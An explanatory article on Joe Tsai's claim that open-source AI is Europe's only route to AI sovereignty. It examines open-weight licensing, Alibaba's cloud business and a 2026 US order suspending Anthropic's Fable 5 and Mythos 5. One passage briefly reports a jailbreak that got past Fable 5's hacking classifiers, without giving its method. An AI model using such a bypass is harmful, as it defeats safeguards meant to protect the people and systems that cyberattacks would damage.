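# Joe Tsai's claim that open source is the only way to AI sovereignty

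## What did Joe Tsai say, and what did he mean?

Joe Tsai is the co-founder and chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese company that runs online marketplaces and a cloud-computing business. It also develops Qwen, a family of AI models, most of which anyone can download. On 7 October 2026, Tsai spoke to founders and investors at Wave by Vento, a technology conference in Turin, in a session called "The Other Side of the Story". He was interviewed by James Anderson, chief investment officer of Lingotto Innovation, an investment business owned by Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company. Much of the conversation was about Alibaba, but Tsai's advice to Europe drew the most attention. Governments and companies there worry about relying on AI from the United States and China.

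Constantin (2026) reported Tsai's remarks for the technology site The Next Web in *Joe Tsai*. Tsai said open source was "the opportunity for Europe" and a way for it "to truly be independent". He added that Europeans talk about technology independence and AI sovereignty, and said, "I think the open source approach is the only way to go."

All of this was about Europe. But the social media title of Constantin's article leaves Europe out, and people often repeat the sentence as advice to every country. Tsai may well believe the wider version, but Europe is an easier case than most because it has factories with plenty of data, trained researchers and money for data centres. The rest of his advice depends on all three.

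### The rest of the advice

The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed Bloomberg's report on the session in *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择* (2026). In this account, Tsai began by saying that no country wants to depend entirely on another's technology, because the other country can stop the supply after a change of government or circumstances. He argued that Europe therefore has to invest seriously in computing infrastructure, and that it should both train and run its models there. American and Chinese labs compete to hire AI researchers, he said, while Europe still makes too little use of them. He thought Europe's advantage lies in industrial data that nobody else has. Chinese factories hold manufacturing records that are very valuable for training models, and many European countries still have a large industrial base. He also praised Europe's new "neoclouds", companies that rent out data centres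 filled with AI chips.

The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported the same advice in *蔡崇信：中国公司在AI上坚定开源，提升知识工作者生产力是最确定的应用场景* (2026) and explained its purpose more clearly. European manufacturers would add their own data to open models and use the result to run their businesses better, on European-built infrastructure.

Tsai more likely said "only" than "best", because Constantin printed Tsai's English sentence. The title of the IT之家 article translates as "open source is Europe's best choice for developing AI", which is a much weaker claim, but that article is a Chinese summary of an English news report.

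According to IT之家, Tsai also said that Chinese companies deliberately favour open models and public research so that people around the world will adopt them, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and other American firms mainly offer closed models. He said the closed American labs no longer write papers because they do not want to share. 澎湃新闻 reported that he compared the open approach to a great university that is open to the whole world and gives its students financial aid. A month later, Gao Xi, a research engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave a plainer reason for openness. 经济参考报's *乌镇峰会"开源" 传递哪些声音* (2026) reports Gao's argument that sharing results and training methods brings general-purpose AI sooner, so a researcher who finds a cheaper way to train should publish it at once and let others check it.

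The remark about papers is wrong if taken literally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still publish a lot of research, including work on safety testing and the inner workings of models. But they have largely stopped publishing how they make their best models. As early as March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its technical report on the model.

### What "open source" covers

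A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text to produce an answer. In training, a computer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to make later ones better. The weights store what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model without having to ask someone else for access.

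Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Answering one question costs far less than training the model, but every question adds to the cost. Training and inference both need compute, meaning the chips and the data centres around them. According to a commentary on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes. An ordinary hard disk can store it, but to answer questions at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of AI chips, which takes more than a dozen of the large chips used in data centres. Tsai told an audience in Paris that one could run Qwen on a notebook computer, which is true of the small Qwen models but not the big ones.

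Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change what it knows or how it behaves. A gearbox maker, for example, might fine-tune a general model on twenty years of its own inspection reports. This takes much less data and compute than training a model from scratch, so Tsai could recommend it to companies that would never build their own.

Developers differ in how much of this they release. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines or a cloud partner's. Customers send it questions through an API (a connection that lets one program use another over the internet). Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though the training data and much of the method may stay secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, and either the training data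 or enough information about the data for someone else to rebuild it. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is fully open, while most Qwen models are only open-weight.

Tsai says "open source" for all of them, as most of the industry does. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that has looked after the accepted definition of open-source software since 1998, uses the term more strictly. Its Open Source AI Definition, which it published in October 2024, requires that anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. For those freedoms to mean something in practice, the developer must also release three things:

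- the weights, on terms that allow all of the above;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data in enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. The data themselves may stay private where the developer cannot lawfully share them, but the developer must describe them and list which parts others can obtain, and where.

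Most models called open source fail on the second and third items. Their developers publish the weights and a program to run them but say little about the data, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a full list would invite copyright suits. Some models also fail on the licence. The press routinely describes Meta's Llama 4 as open, for example, but its terms withhold rights to the model from individuals and companies based in the European Union, the audience Tsai addressed. Alibaba has released most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions, but without the data and training code. When the Open Source Initiative tested its definition on existing models, OLMo and a handful of other research models passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not. Some free-software advocates, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, thought even this standard too lax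 because it lets developers withhold data.

Tsai's argument only partly depends on the strict definition of open source. A country needs the weights and an irrevocable licence to keep using a model. The training data and code matter if it wants to find out what went into the model or build the next one without the original developer.

### What AI sovereignty means

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using, adapting and governing AI without permission from another state or a foreign company. In Paris, Tsai joked that ten Europeans would give twelve definitions, then reduced the definitions to two worries. One is the "kill switch", the fear that a foreign supplier or its government will turn the technology off. The other is privacy, because people want to use AI on their confidential data without the data getting out.

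No country has complete sovereignty of this sort, and few have none. The Fudan commentary rejects self-sufficiency as a goal for Europe and instead recommends "strategic optionality", which it explains as being able to operate and change suppliers without any single foreign government or company being able to cut off supply. On that view, a country gains sovereignty each time it adds a supplier or removes a point at which one outsider could halt everything.

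AI sovereignty can also be divided into layers, since a country can be independent in one and dependent in another. Suppose two Italian ministries want a model to summarise tax files. One buys access to a closed American model, while the other downloads a Chinese open-weight model and has an Italian company run it.

| Layer | American closed model, bought as a service | Chinese open-weight model, run in Italy |
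|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly American designs, which the supplier or its cloud partner owns | Probably American designs too, which the Italian company has to buy |
| Data centres | The supplier or its cloud partner runs them | The Italian company runs them |
| Model | The supplier holds the weights and can change or withdraw the model | The ministry has a copy that nobody can recall |
| Data | Tax files go to the supplier's machines | Tax files stay in Italy |
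| Law | European and American law both bind the supplier | European and Italian law apply, with the terms of the model's licence |

The second ministry is better off in the middle rows, but it still depends on American chip designers for hardware, and on a Chinese company if it wants a better model next year.

### The argument, step by step

Tsai's points fit together fairly naturally as an argument, though he has not set them out as a proof. He made the first two in Turin and had already explained the third and fourth in Paris in June.

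1. No country wants to depend wholly on another country's technology.
2. A change of government, or of circumstances, in the supplier's country can end the supply.
3. A closed model stays in the supplier's hands, so the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, can end access to it.
4. A country can download an open model and run it at home, where the developer no longer has any say.
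5. So open models are the only way to AI sovereignty.

Steps 1 to 4 support only the claim that a country using a foreign model is less exposed if the model is open. Step 5, that open source is the only way to sovereignty, also requires that the country have no other way to get its own copy of a model's weights. There are at least two other ways. The country could train its own model and keep it closed, or make a private arrangement with a foreign developer. Tsai mentioned the second option in Paris, when he described new companies that run a choice of models for customers. He said such a company could offer closed models too, as long as the developer agreed to open up the weights "in a private context". He also allowed, in passing, that Europe might develop its own models in the long term.

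Money is probably why Tsai calls open source the only way. In Turin he put this year's investment by the big American cloud companies at around $1tn, which China does not match, and he has said elsewhere that building every part of AI is for large economies. If a country cannot afford to train a leading model and no American lab will license its weights, only open models remain. Those conditions depend on costs and on what companies will agree to, so they may hold for Europe but not for India, or in 2026 but not in 2029.

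The phrase "open source approach" also covers more than one strategy. Europe could download Qwen, or it could train its own model and publish the weights. The second option costs far more but leaves much less in the hands of a Chinese company. Tsai's advice on industrial data suggests an option in between, which is to take an existing open model and train it further on data from European factories.

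### Necessary, or also sufficient

"The only way" can suggest that a country cannot have AI sovereignty without open models, or that open models are all it needs. People easily confuse the two, and a minister who hears that open source is the way to sovereignty may conclude that downloading a model is enough.

Tsai claims only that open models are necessary for AI sovereignty. If he thought they were enough, he would have had no reason to tell the same audience to build data centres. 澎湃新闻 reports him saying that Europe has to build the infrastructure needed to run open models, and IT之家 reports that he asked for both training and inference to take place on European soil.

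A counterexample to Tsai's claim would be a country that can keep using, adapting and governing capable AI without any open model, either by building its own or by securing a contract that no foreign government can break. Showing that a country with open models still depends on foreign chips would not refute him, because he more or less said so himself. Sovereignty also comes in degrees, and every country can have a little without open models, for instance by paying two rival suppliers. Anyone defending the word "only" therefore has to say how much sovereignty they mean.

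### How the claim changed

Tsai argued for open source before he tied it to sovereignty. At a forum in Singapore in March 2025, he said that open models would multiply the applications of AI, because people outside the largest technology companies could build on them too (Alibaba, 2025).

By February 2026, Tsai had begun to talk about sovereignty. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai, according to Business Today, he said that governments concerned about data privacy could put an open model on their own secure infrastructure and "claim sovereignty and claim ownership of the model". He did not call it the only way. He described building all the infrastructure for AI as "a game for large economies" and advised every government to begin by finding the right use for AI. He also gave a commercial reason why Chinese companies publish their models: paying for software as an online service never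 fully caught on in China, so selling access through an API had never been the main business there. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who shared the stage, went further and said that open source gives "total transparency" into what happens inside a model. That is not true of open-weight models, because the weights do not show what data went into them, and researchers can still interpret only part of what they do. Alibaba's own report from Dubai, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), focused instead on Tsai's explanation that the company earns its money from people who train and run models on its cloud.

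Tsai made his fullest statement on 18 June 2026 at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, which Ye's *‘We’re all in’* (2026) covered for the South China Morning Post. European access to AI was in the news because certain American models were withdrawn that month. According to a machine-made transcript, *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026), Tsai said that open source answers both fears of a kill switch and concerns about privacy. A downloaded Qwen model, he said, "will have nothing to do with Alibaba", and a company can train it further on its own data behind its own firewall. But his conclusion was careful: "open source is one of the approaches to achieve some degree of sovereignty." He did not claim there that open models are either necessary or sufficient for sovereignty, and this position is easier to defend than anything he said later.

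He was less precise about his competitors. He said "all the American players" had closed their models, although OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models alongside the products they sell. He also said that whatever people type into a chatbot goes into a pool for further training. That can happen with consumer chatbots, depending on the user's settings, but the big American labs promise not to train on business customers' data by default.

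The interviewer then asked how Europe could trust China not to cut it off one day. "You can't," Tsai replied, explaining that nobody can rely on a foreign government never to do harm. He advised Europe to stop keeping all its eggs in one basket and get a second one. Caixin's *In AI Pitch, Alibaba Chairman Urges Europe to Look Beyond U.S. Tech* (2026) confirms the answer and describes the talk as a case for spreading purchases among suppliers. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026), which has the same title as the transcript, does not include the sovereignty remarks.

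In June, Tsai called open source "one of the approaches", but by October he was calling it "the only way to go". The available accounts of his Turin remarks include no new argument that would explain the change. He may have put it more strongly simply because he was speaking at a conference.

In his next big speech, Tsai used "only" about spreading AI rather than about sovereignty. He spoke on 3 November 2026 at the opening of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China, which had open source as its official theme. "Only open source can spread AI," he said (the translation is loose), and only once AI has spread can there be a lasting and inclusive age of intelligence. *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办？* (李, 2026) quotes him on his recent travels in Europe, where people had asked him about closed models. He answered that an open model benefits more people and keeps data safe in the user's own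 data centre. He no longer mentioned the kill switch when describing European worries. 三言财经's *蔡崇信：AI只有开源开放，才能普惠普及* (2026) reports him saying that thanks to open source, AI no longer belongs to a few technological powers, and that it does most for developing countries and for languages with few speakers. *乌镇峰会，何以“开源”* (2026), in the provincial newspaper 浙江日报, adds that developers in emerging economies can build on open models instead of starting from zero. Tsai also dropped the commercial explanation he had given in Dubai, and said instead that Chinese companies had all chosen open source out of a spirit of innovation that puts the common good above private gain.

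## Who gains from the advice, and who else gives it?

Nine months before he spoke about the common good in Wuzhen, Tsai described the business case for open models on a panel in Dubai. According to Alibaba's own account of the panel, he divided the companies that publish models into two groups. Some only make models, and they struggle to earn money from a product that people can download for free. Others, which he calls "full-stack" companies, also own the data centres that models run on and the applications that people use them through. He counts Alibaba and Google among these. A full-stack company can give the model away and charge for something else, and Alibaba charges mainly for cloud computing, meaning the use of its computers over the internet.

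### How a free model earns money

The business works like this:

1. Alibaba trains a model once, at great expense. Each further copy costs it almost nothing, so a free download costs it little except a sale it might have made.
2. Many more developers try a free model, fine-tune it and build products on it than would ever pay for one.
3. Those products use compute every time a customer opens them. The largest Qwen models need more chips than most companies own, so developers rent.
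4. Some of them rent from Alibaba, which has the model installed and ready to run.

Economists call goods that people use together, such as printers and ink, complements. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Alibaba has cut the price of the model to zero and sells the computing power to run it.

Suppose an insurer uses Qwen3.8-Max, a large model that Alibaba released in August 2026, to read claims. Alibaba charged $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $6 per million of output. At those prices, an insurer that sends ten billion tokens a month and gets one billion back pays Alibaba $26,000 a month, but it pays Alibaba nothing if it downloads the model and runs it on its own machines.

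The fourth step is therefore the weak one. Rival cloud companies can download the same weights and rent them out without having paid for the training. Alibaba has two defences. One is to make the paid version better. DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, reported in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* that the downloadable version handles only text and has a lower limit on document length, while the paid one also accepts images and video. The other defence is convenience. Qwen recommends the paid service on the download page to anyone who would rather not maintain machines.

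The other defence is Alibaba's own licence for Qwen3.8-Max. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* sets out the main restriction. A company that offers the model as a service, or builds a work assistant on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba once its revenue passes $50m in any twelve months. The news site Forkast read this as a barrier to competitors building their own computing businesses on Alibaba's model.

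Those competitors include the neoclouds that Tsai praised in Turin. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, already had revenue of more than $100m in 2024, so it would need Alibaba's agreement to sell access to Qwen3.8-Max. A ministry that runs the model for its own staff wouldn't need that agreement. But a country that wants its own companies to serve the best open Qwen model to everyone else still needs a foreign company's permission, which AI sovereignty is supposed to make unnecessary. The smaller Qwen models don't have this condition.

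### What Alibaba spends and what it earns

According to Constantin, Tsai said in Turin that Alibaba puts about $25bn a year of cash from e-commerce into AI and had doubled its capital spending on computing (buildings and equipment) in each of the past three years. The latest growth is slower. Capital spending rose 75% in the quarter from April to June (Chan 2026, *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows*) and 60% in the next quarter (饶 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). It totalled about 118bn yuan ($17bn) over the two quarters, well above half of the $25bn Tsai gave for a full year. More cash left the company than came in during both quarters, and in August Alibaba sold HK$80bn of new shares to pay for AI.

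Constantin also repeated a claim from August that AI spending had cut Alibaba's quarterly profit by 75%. Profit did fall that much, from 43.1bn yuan to 10.5bn, but AI was only one cause. In its results announcement, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), Alibaba blamed lower operating profit, smaller gains from selling investments and smaller paper gains on shares it holds. Telecompaper's *Alibaba profits fall on weak e-commerce sales* also cites slow online shopping and a large fine in the European Union. Adjusted operating profit, which leaves out investment gains, is a better guide to the cost of AI. It fell 30%, which Alibaba attributed mainly to spending on technology. Net profit tripled in the following quarter, again largely because of investments.

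Since this summer Alibaba has reported its cloud separately from the division that makes Qwen and runs its consumer and office apps. The results for July to September 2026, which 饶 reports, show where the money comes in:

| July–September 2026 | Cloud and computing | AI lab and apps |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 61.0bn yuan | 4.4bn yuan |
| Growth over a year | 53% | 51% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | 8.8bn yuan profit | 10.5bn yuan loss |

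Tsai's account predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that free models bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. Part of the lab's loss comes from running the Qwen chatbot for consumers, and part of the cloud's growth comes from the lab's own model training. Carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms are also buying more computing, and the figures do not separate those who came to Alibaba because of a free model from those who would have come anyway.

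The free models have spread. In February 2026 Alibaba counted more than a billion downloads, and eWeek put Alibaba's August count at more than three billion, with over 300,000 models that others had derived from Qwen. In November, according to 第一财经's *蔡崇信最新发声* (2026), Tsai told the Wuzhen conference that Alibaba had open-sourced more than 470 models and passed four billion downloads. These are the company's own totals, and they do not measure the number of users, because one firm's servers may download the same file hundreds of times and a single download may serve a million customers.

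### The European data centres

Alibaba wants some of this computing business in Europe. Two weeks before Tsai spoke in Turin, it announced its first cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that each serve one area, in Finland, the Netherlands and Turkey (Euronews, *Alibaba’s AI push reaches deeper into Europe with new cloud regions*, 2026). *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the company is expanding in Germany and France, and links the plans to customers' demand for data sovereignty, which here means keeping data in their own country.

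Tsai was advising Europeans to adopt open models, and to run them in Europe, just as his company was preparing to sell them European computing. The advice only partly serves Alibaba, because he also told Europe to build its own infrastructure, and a German manufacturer that runs Qwen at a German neocloud pays the neocloud rather than Alibaba. Alibaba would still gain something, because engineers who know Qwen may choose its services later, but it would gain much more if Europe adopted open models without building its own infrastructure.

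Alibaba may also scale back the expansion. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), told investors in November that changing policies on computing around the world would affect the company's data-centre plans in China and abroad. He said that, on a first assessment, Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing and investment.

### The models Alibaba keeps

Tsai contrasts open Chinese companies with closed American ones, but Alibaba sells closed models too. From January 2025 until August 2026, it published smaller models but none from Max, its most capable line.

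In early March 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's technical work, announced that he was leaving, and several colleagues also left. Alibaba then released three closed models in one week around the start of April, including Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, noted that Alibaba's newer image and video models were also missing from Hugging Face, the site where most developers get open models, and concluded that the company was abandoning the open tradition that had made Qwen popular. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* linked the shift to the change of leadership and suggested that Alibaba now cared more about earning revenue from its best models than about getting them widely used. The departures cannot fully explain the shift, since the Max models were closed long before March.

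Alibaba changed course again in August. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on the 2nd and published the weights within a week, which it had never done for a Max model. Moonshot, a Chinese rival, had just released Kimi K3, the most capable open-weight model up to then, and Alibaba may have wanted to compete with it. When Tsai spoke in Turin, people could download his company's best model, though the download lacked a few of its abilities.

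That changed 40 days later, on 16 November, when Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Customers can use it only through Alibaba's API and apps. On 4 December the company released a much smaller Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) describes as the first open model in the series.

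| Model | Launch | Can people download it? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August 2026 | Yes, in a text-only version | Alibaba's own licence, with the $50m condition |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Yes, with all its abilities | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No | Paid API and Alibaba's apps |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |

The new open model has 35 billion weights, about a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max, and uses only three billion of them for each token, so it runs quickly on modest machines. It is a good model for its size. 智东西 reports that it scores 25 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is five points more than Qwen3.8-27B and three fewer than GPT-6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026) reports that a compressed version fits on a single graphics card, and that Alibaba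 began selling access to the model on chips of its own design the day it was released.

Alibaba's choices make commercial sense. A model that runs on one graphics card wins Alibaba many developers and loses it few sales, because people who can run it themselves would not have paid much for the service. But few customers can run a flagship with 2.4 trillion weights, and those who can are large buyers or competing cloud companies. Alibaba therefore has the most reason to publish a flagship when it is behind and needs attention, and the least when it can sell access to the model. It could still publish Qwen4-Max, but it has already taken longer than the week it needed in August.

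None of this refutes the argument Tsai made in Turin. A European company that downloaded Qwen3.8-Max in September still has it, while one that builds on Qwen4-Max depends on a foreign supplier in the way he warned against. But his argument supports open models, and Alibaba releases only some of its models openly. Europe can rely on the Qwen models it has already downloaded, but it will get the next ones only if publishing them suits Alibaba and Beijing allows it.

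### The same claim from other people

Three well-known advocates of open source in North America and Europe make much the same claim as Tsai, for different reasons and with different interests.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, spoke at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York in 2026. His main concern was culture. He argued that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that every assistant is biased in some way. If a few companies on the American West Coast and in China make all of them, smaller languages and cultures will suffer, and so will democracy. He said the world needs many different assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, so LeCun concluded that "the only way to get to that point is open-source AI platforms", which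 each country can adapt.

LeCun wants countries to do more than download what a company has published. He promotes Project Tapestry, in which partners would train a common model together. Each country would train on its own archives at home and send the others only the resulting numbers, from which the partners would build the shared model. That would give countries a say in the original model as well as in their own versions. Tapestry has only just begun, and LeCun hopes to have it in production by early 2027.

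LeCun also has a stake. He helped launch Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a new AI company, and Tapestry, which needs partners and would grow faster with government support. He names Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the interested businesses, and all three sell chips used to train models. But he argued for open models throughout his later years at Meta and has continued to do so since he left.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, put the claim most briefly when he told WIRED that there is no sovereignty without open source. Like Tsai, he says open source is necessary for sovereignty, but neither says it is sufficient. Delangue's company gains whenever developers publish or download open models, because it hosts them and sells paid accounts and computing to its users. Alibaba may be one of its customers, since Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face carries the label of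 a paid plan. Hugging Face staff published *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) the same day Alibaba released the small Qwen4 model. But Hugging Face would do just as well if the popular open models came from Paris or Seattle, so Delangue has less reason than Tsai to care whose models Europe picks.

Mark Surman is the president of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In *Mozilla President* (2026), a commentary for Fortune, he argues that middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the European countries should develop open-source AI together, so that neither Silicon Valley nor Chinese labs control it. He points to Canada's national AI strategy and to European Union plans to favour open source in public purchasing. Mozilla also stands to gain, though less than Alibaba, because its companies make open-source AI tools for developers and its venture fund invests in technology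 firms.

Surman's evidence is weaker than his proposal. He cites an estimate that open source is worth $8.8tn, but it covers ordinary software, not AI models. He also cites a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The study found that the share of open models rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025, with much of that growth coming from Chinese models, including Qwen. This shows that developers like open models, but it is little evidence that middle powers can make them.

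LeCun, Delangue and Surman all benefit from open models, so their agreement with Tsai does not count as three independent confirmations. Their disagreements with him are more useful. LeCun counts Chinese companies as part of the problem, and Surman wants a coalition without them. One can agree with all three that sovereignty needs open models and still turn down the ones Tsai offers.

### What an interest does to an argument

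Alibaba's profits may explain why Tsai recommends open models, but his advice may still be right. Whether a downloaded model keeps running when its maker objects doesn't depend on those profits, and anyone with a suitable computer can test it.

Tsai's business interest does affect how much his word alone should count. He would probably have recommended open source in Turin whether or not it was Europe's best course, so his recommendation is very weak evidence that it was. His admission in Paris that Europe cannot trust China never to cut it off is more credible than his praise for Qwen, because his business gave him reason to say the opposite.

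A speaker's commercial interest also suggests what to check first. For Tsai, this includes the licence on Alibaba's largest open model, the flagship model that Alibaba kept closed, and the word "only", which rules out routes to sovereignty that Alibaba does not sell. The American labs' warnings that open models are dangerous or second-rate deserve the same scrutiny, because those labs earn their money from closed models.

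## Can a country be cut off from a closed model?

Some countries are already cut off from closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia or Iran, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests from developers in China. Tsai's European listeners worried instead about whether a country on good terms with the United States could lose access to a closed model that its companies already pay for. In June 2026, users in every country, including the United States, lost access to Anthropic's two best models, most of them for nearly three weeks.

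### From 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strict safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted companies and agencies that use it to find and repair flaws in software.

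At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

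The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found one for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws.

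Anthropic later tested other models on the same task and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere, including from China.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of these partners were American. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

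| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed American organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Listed American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for others |

Fable 5 came back slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often and sends those requests to an older model. The company also promised to let the government test its most advanced models before release, and foreign customers had no say in that promise or in the changes to Fable 5.

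### How the order worked

American export controls normally change slowly, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafts a rule, publishes it and takes comments. But BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. The letter is legally binding and takes effect at once. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*.

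*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used these powers to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

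It was also the first time that the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Exports had usually been things that crossed a border, such as chips, drawings or files. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreigner there. Using a closed model from abroad fits neither case well. When an engineer in Lyon uses Fable 5, a question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay where they are.

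BIS had said in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still found the government's authority plausible. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls without settling whether it had the power to impose them.

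Open-weight models have so far escaped American export controls, as Reddie notes, because nobody can control the spread of a file that people worldwide have already copied. The June order could work only because Anthropic had kept the weights private.

Customers could do little about it. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. They do not explain why, but contracts for online services commonly let the supplier suspend the service when the law requires it, without compensating customers. Some customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but a contract that makes Anthropic pay for an interruption cannot stop the US government from ordering one.

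### What users abroad lost

In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Beatrice Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Fortune, 2026). The practical damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short a time for a hospital to build much on it, and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. The same order would have done far more damage a year after release.

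The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more, because organisations use it to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. From 26 June, listed American organisations could resume looking for flaws while European ones waited. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. They also say most break-ins still succeed because of basic failings, such as outdated software, and a country can fix those without Mythos.

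European politicians reacted more to their dependence on American technology than to the immediate loss. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation that relied on other countries for technology could be cut off overnight. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports a narrower response from the European Commission. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe's reliance on American technology was something "we have always known, but never really felt".

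G7 leaders met at Evian, France, the following week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed America's recognition that the most capable models can be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). The Reuters report *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) adds his argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, was more conciliatory and said that both sides would gain if the EU used the best models.

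The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Tsai spoke in Paris the day after the summit, while both of Anthropic's models were still off.

### What has changed since

Commerce was still blocking Fable 5 when the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve customers one by one (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*). About 20 partners had access at first (The Next Web, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). Government testers then examined the model, and the administration cleared it for public release in early July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

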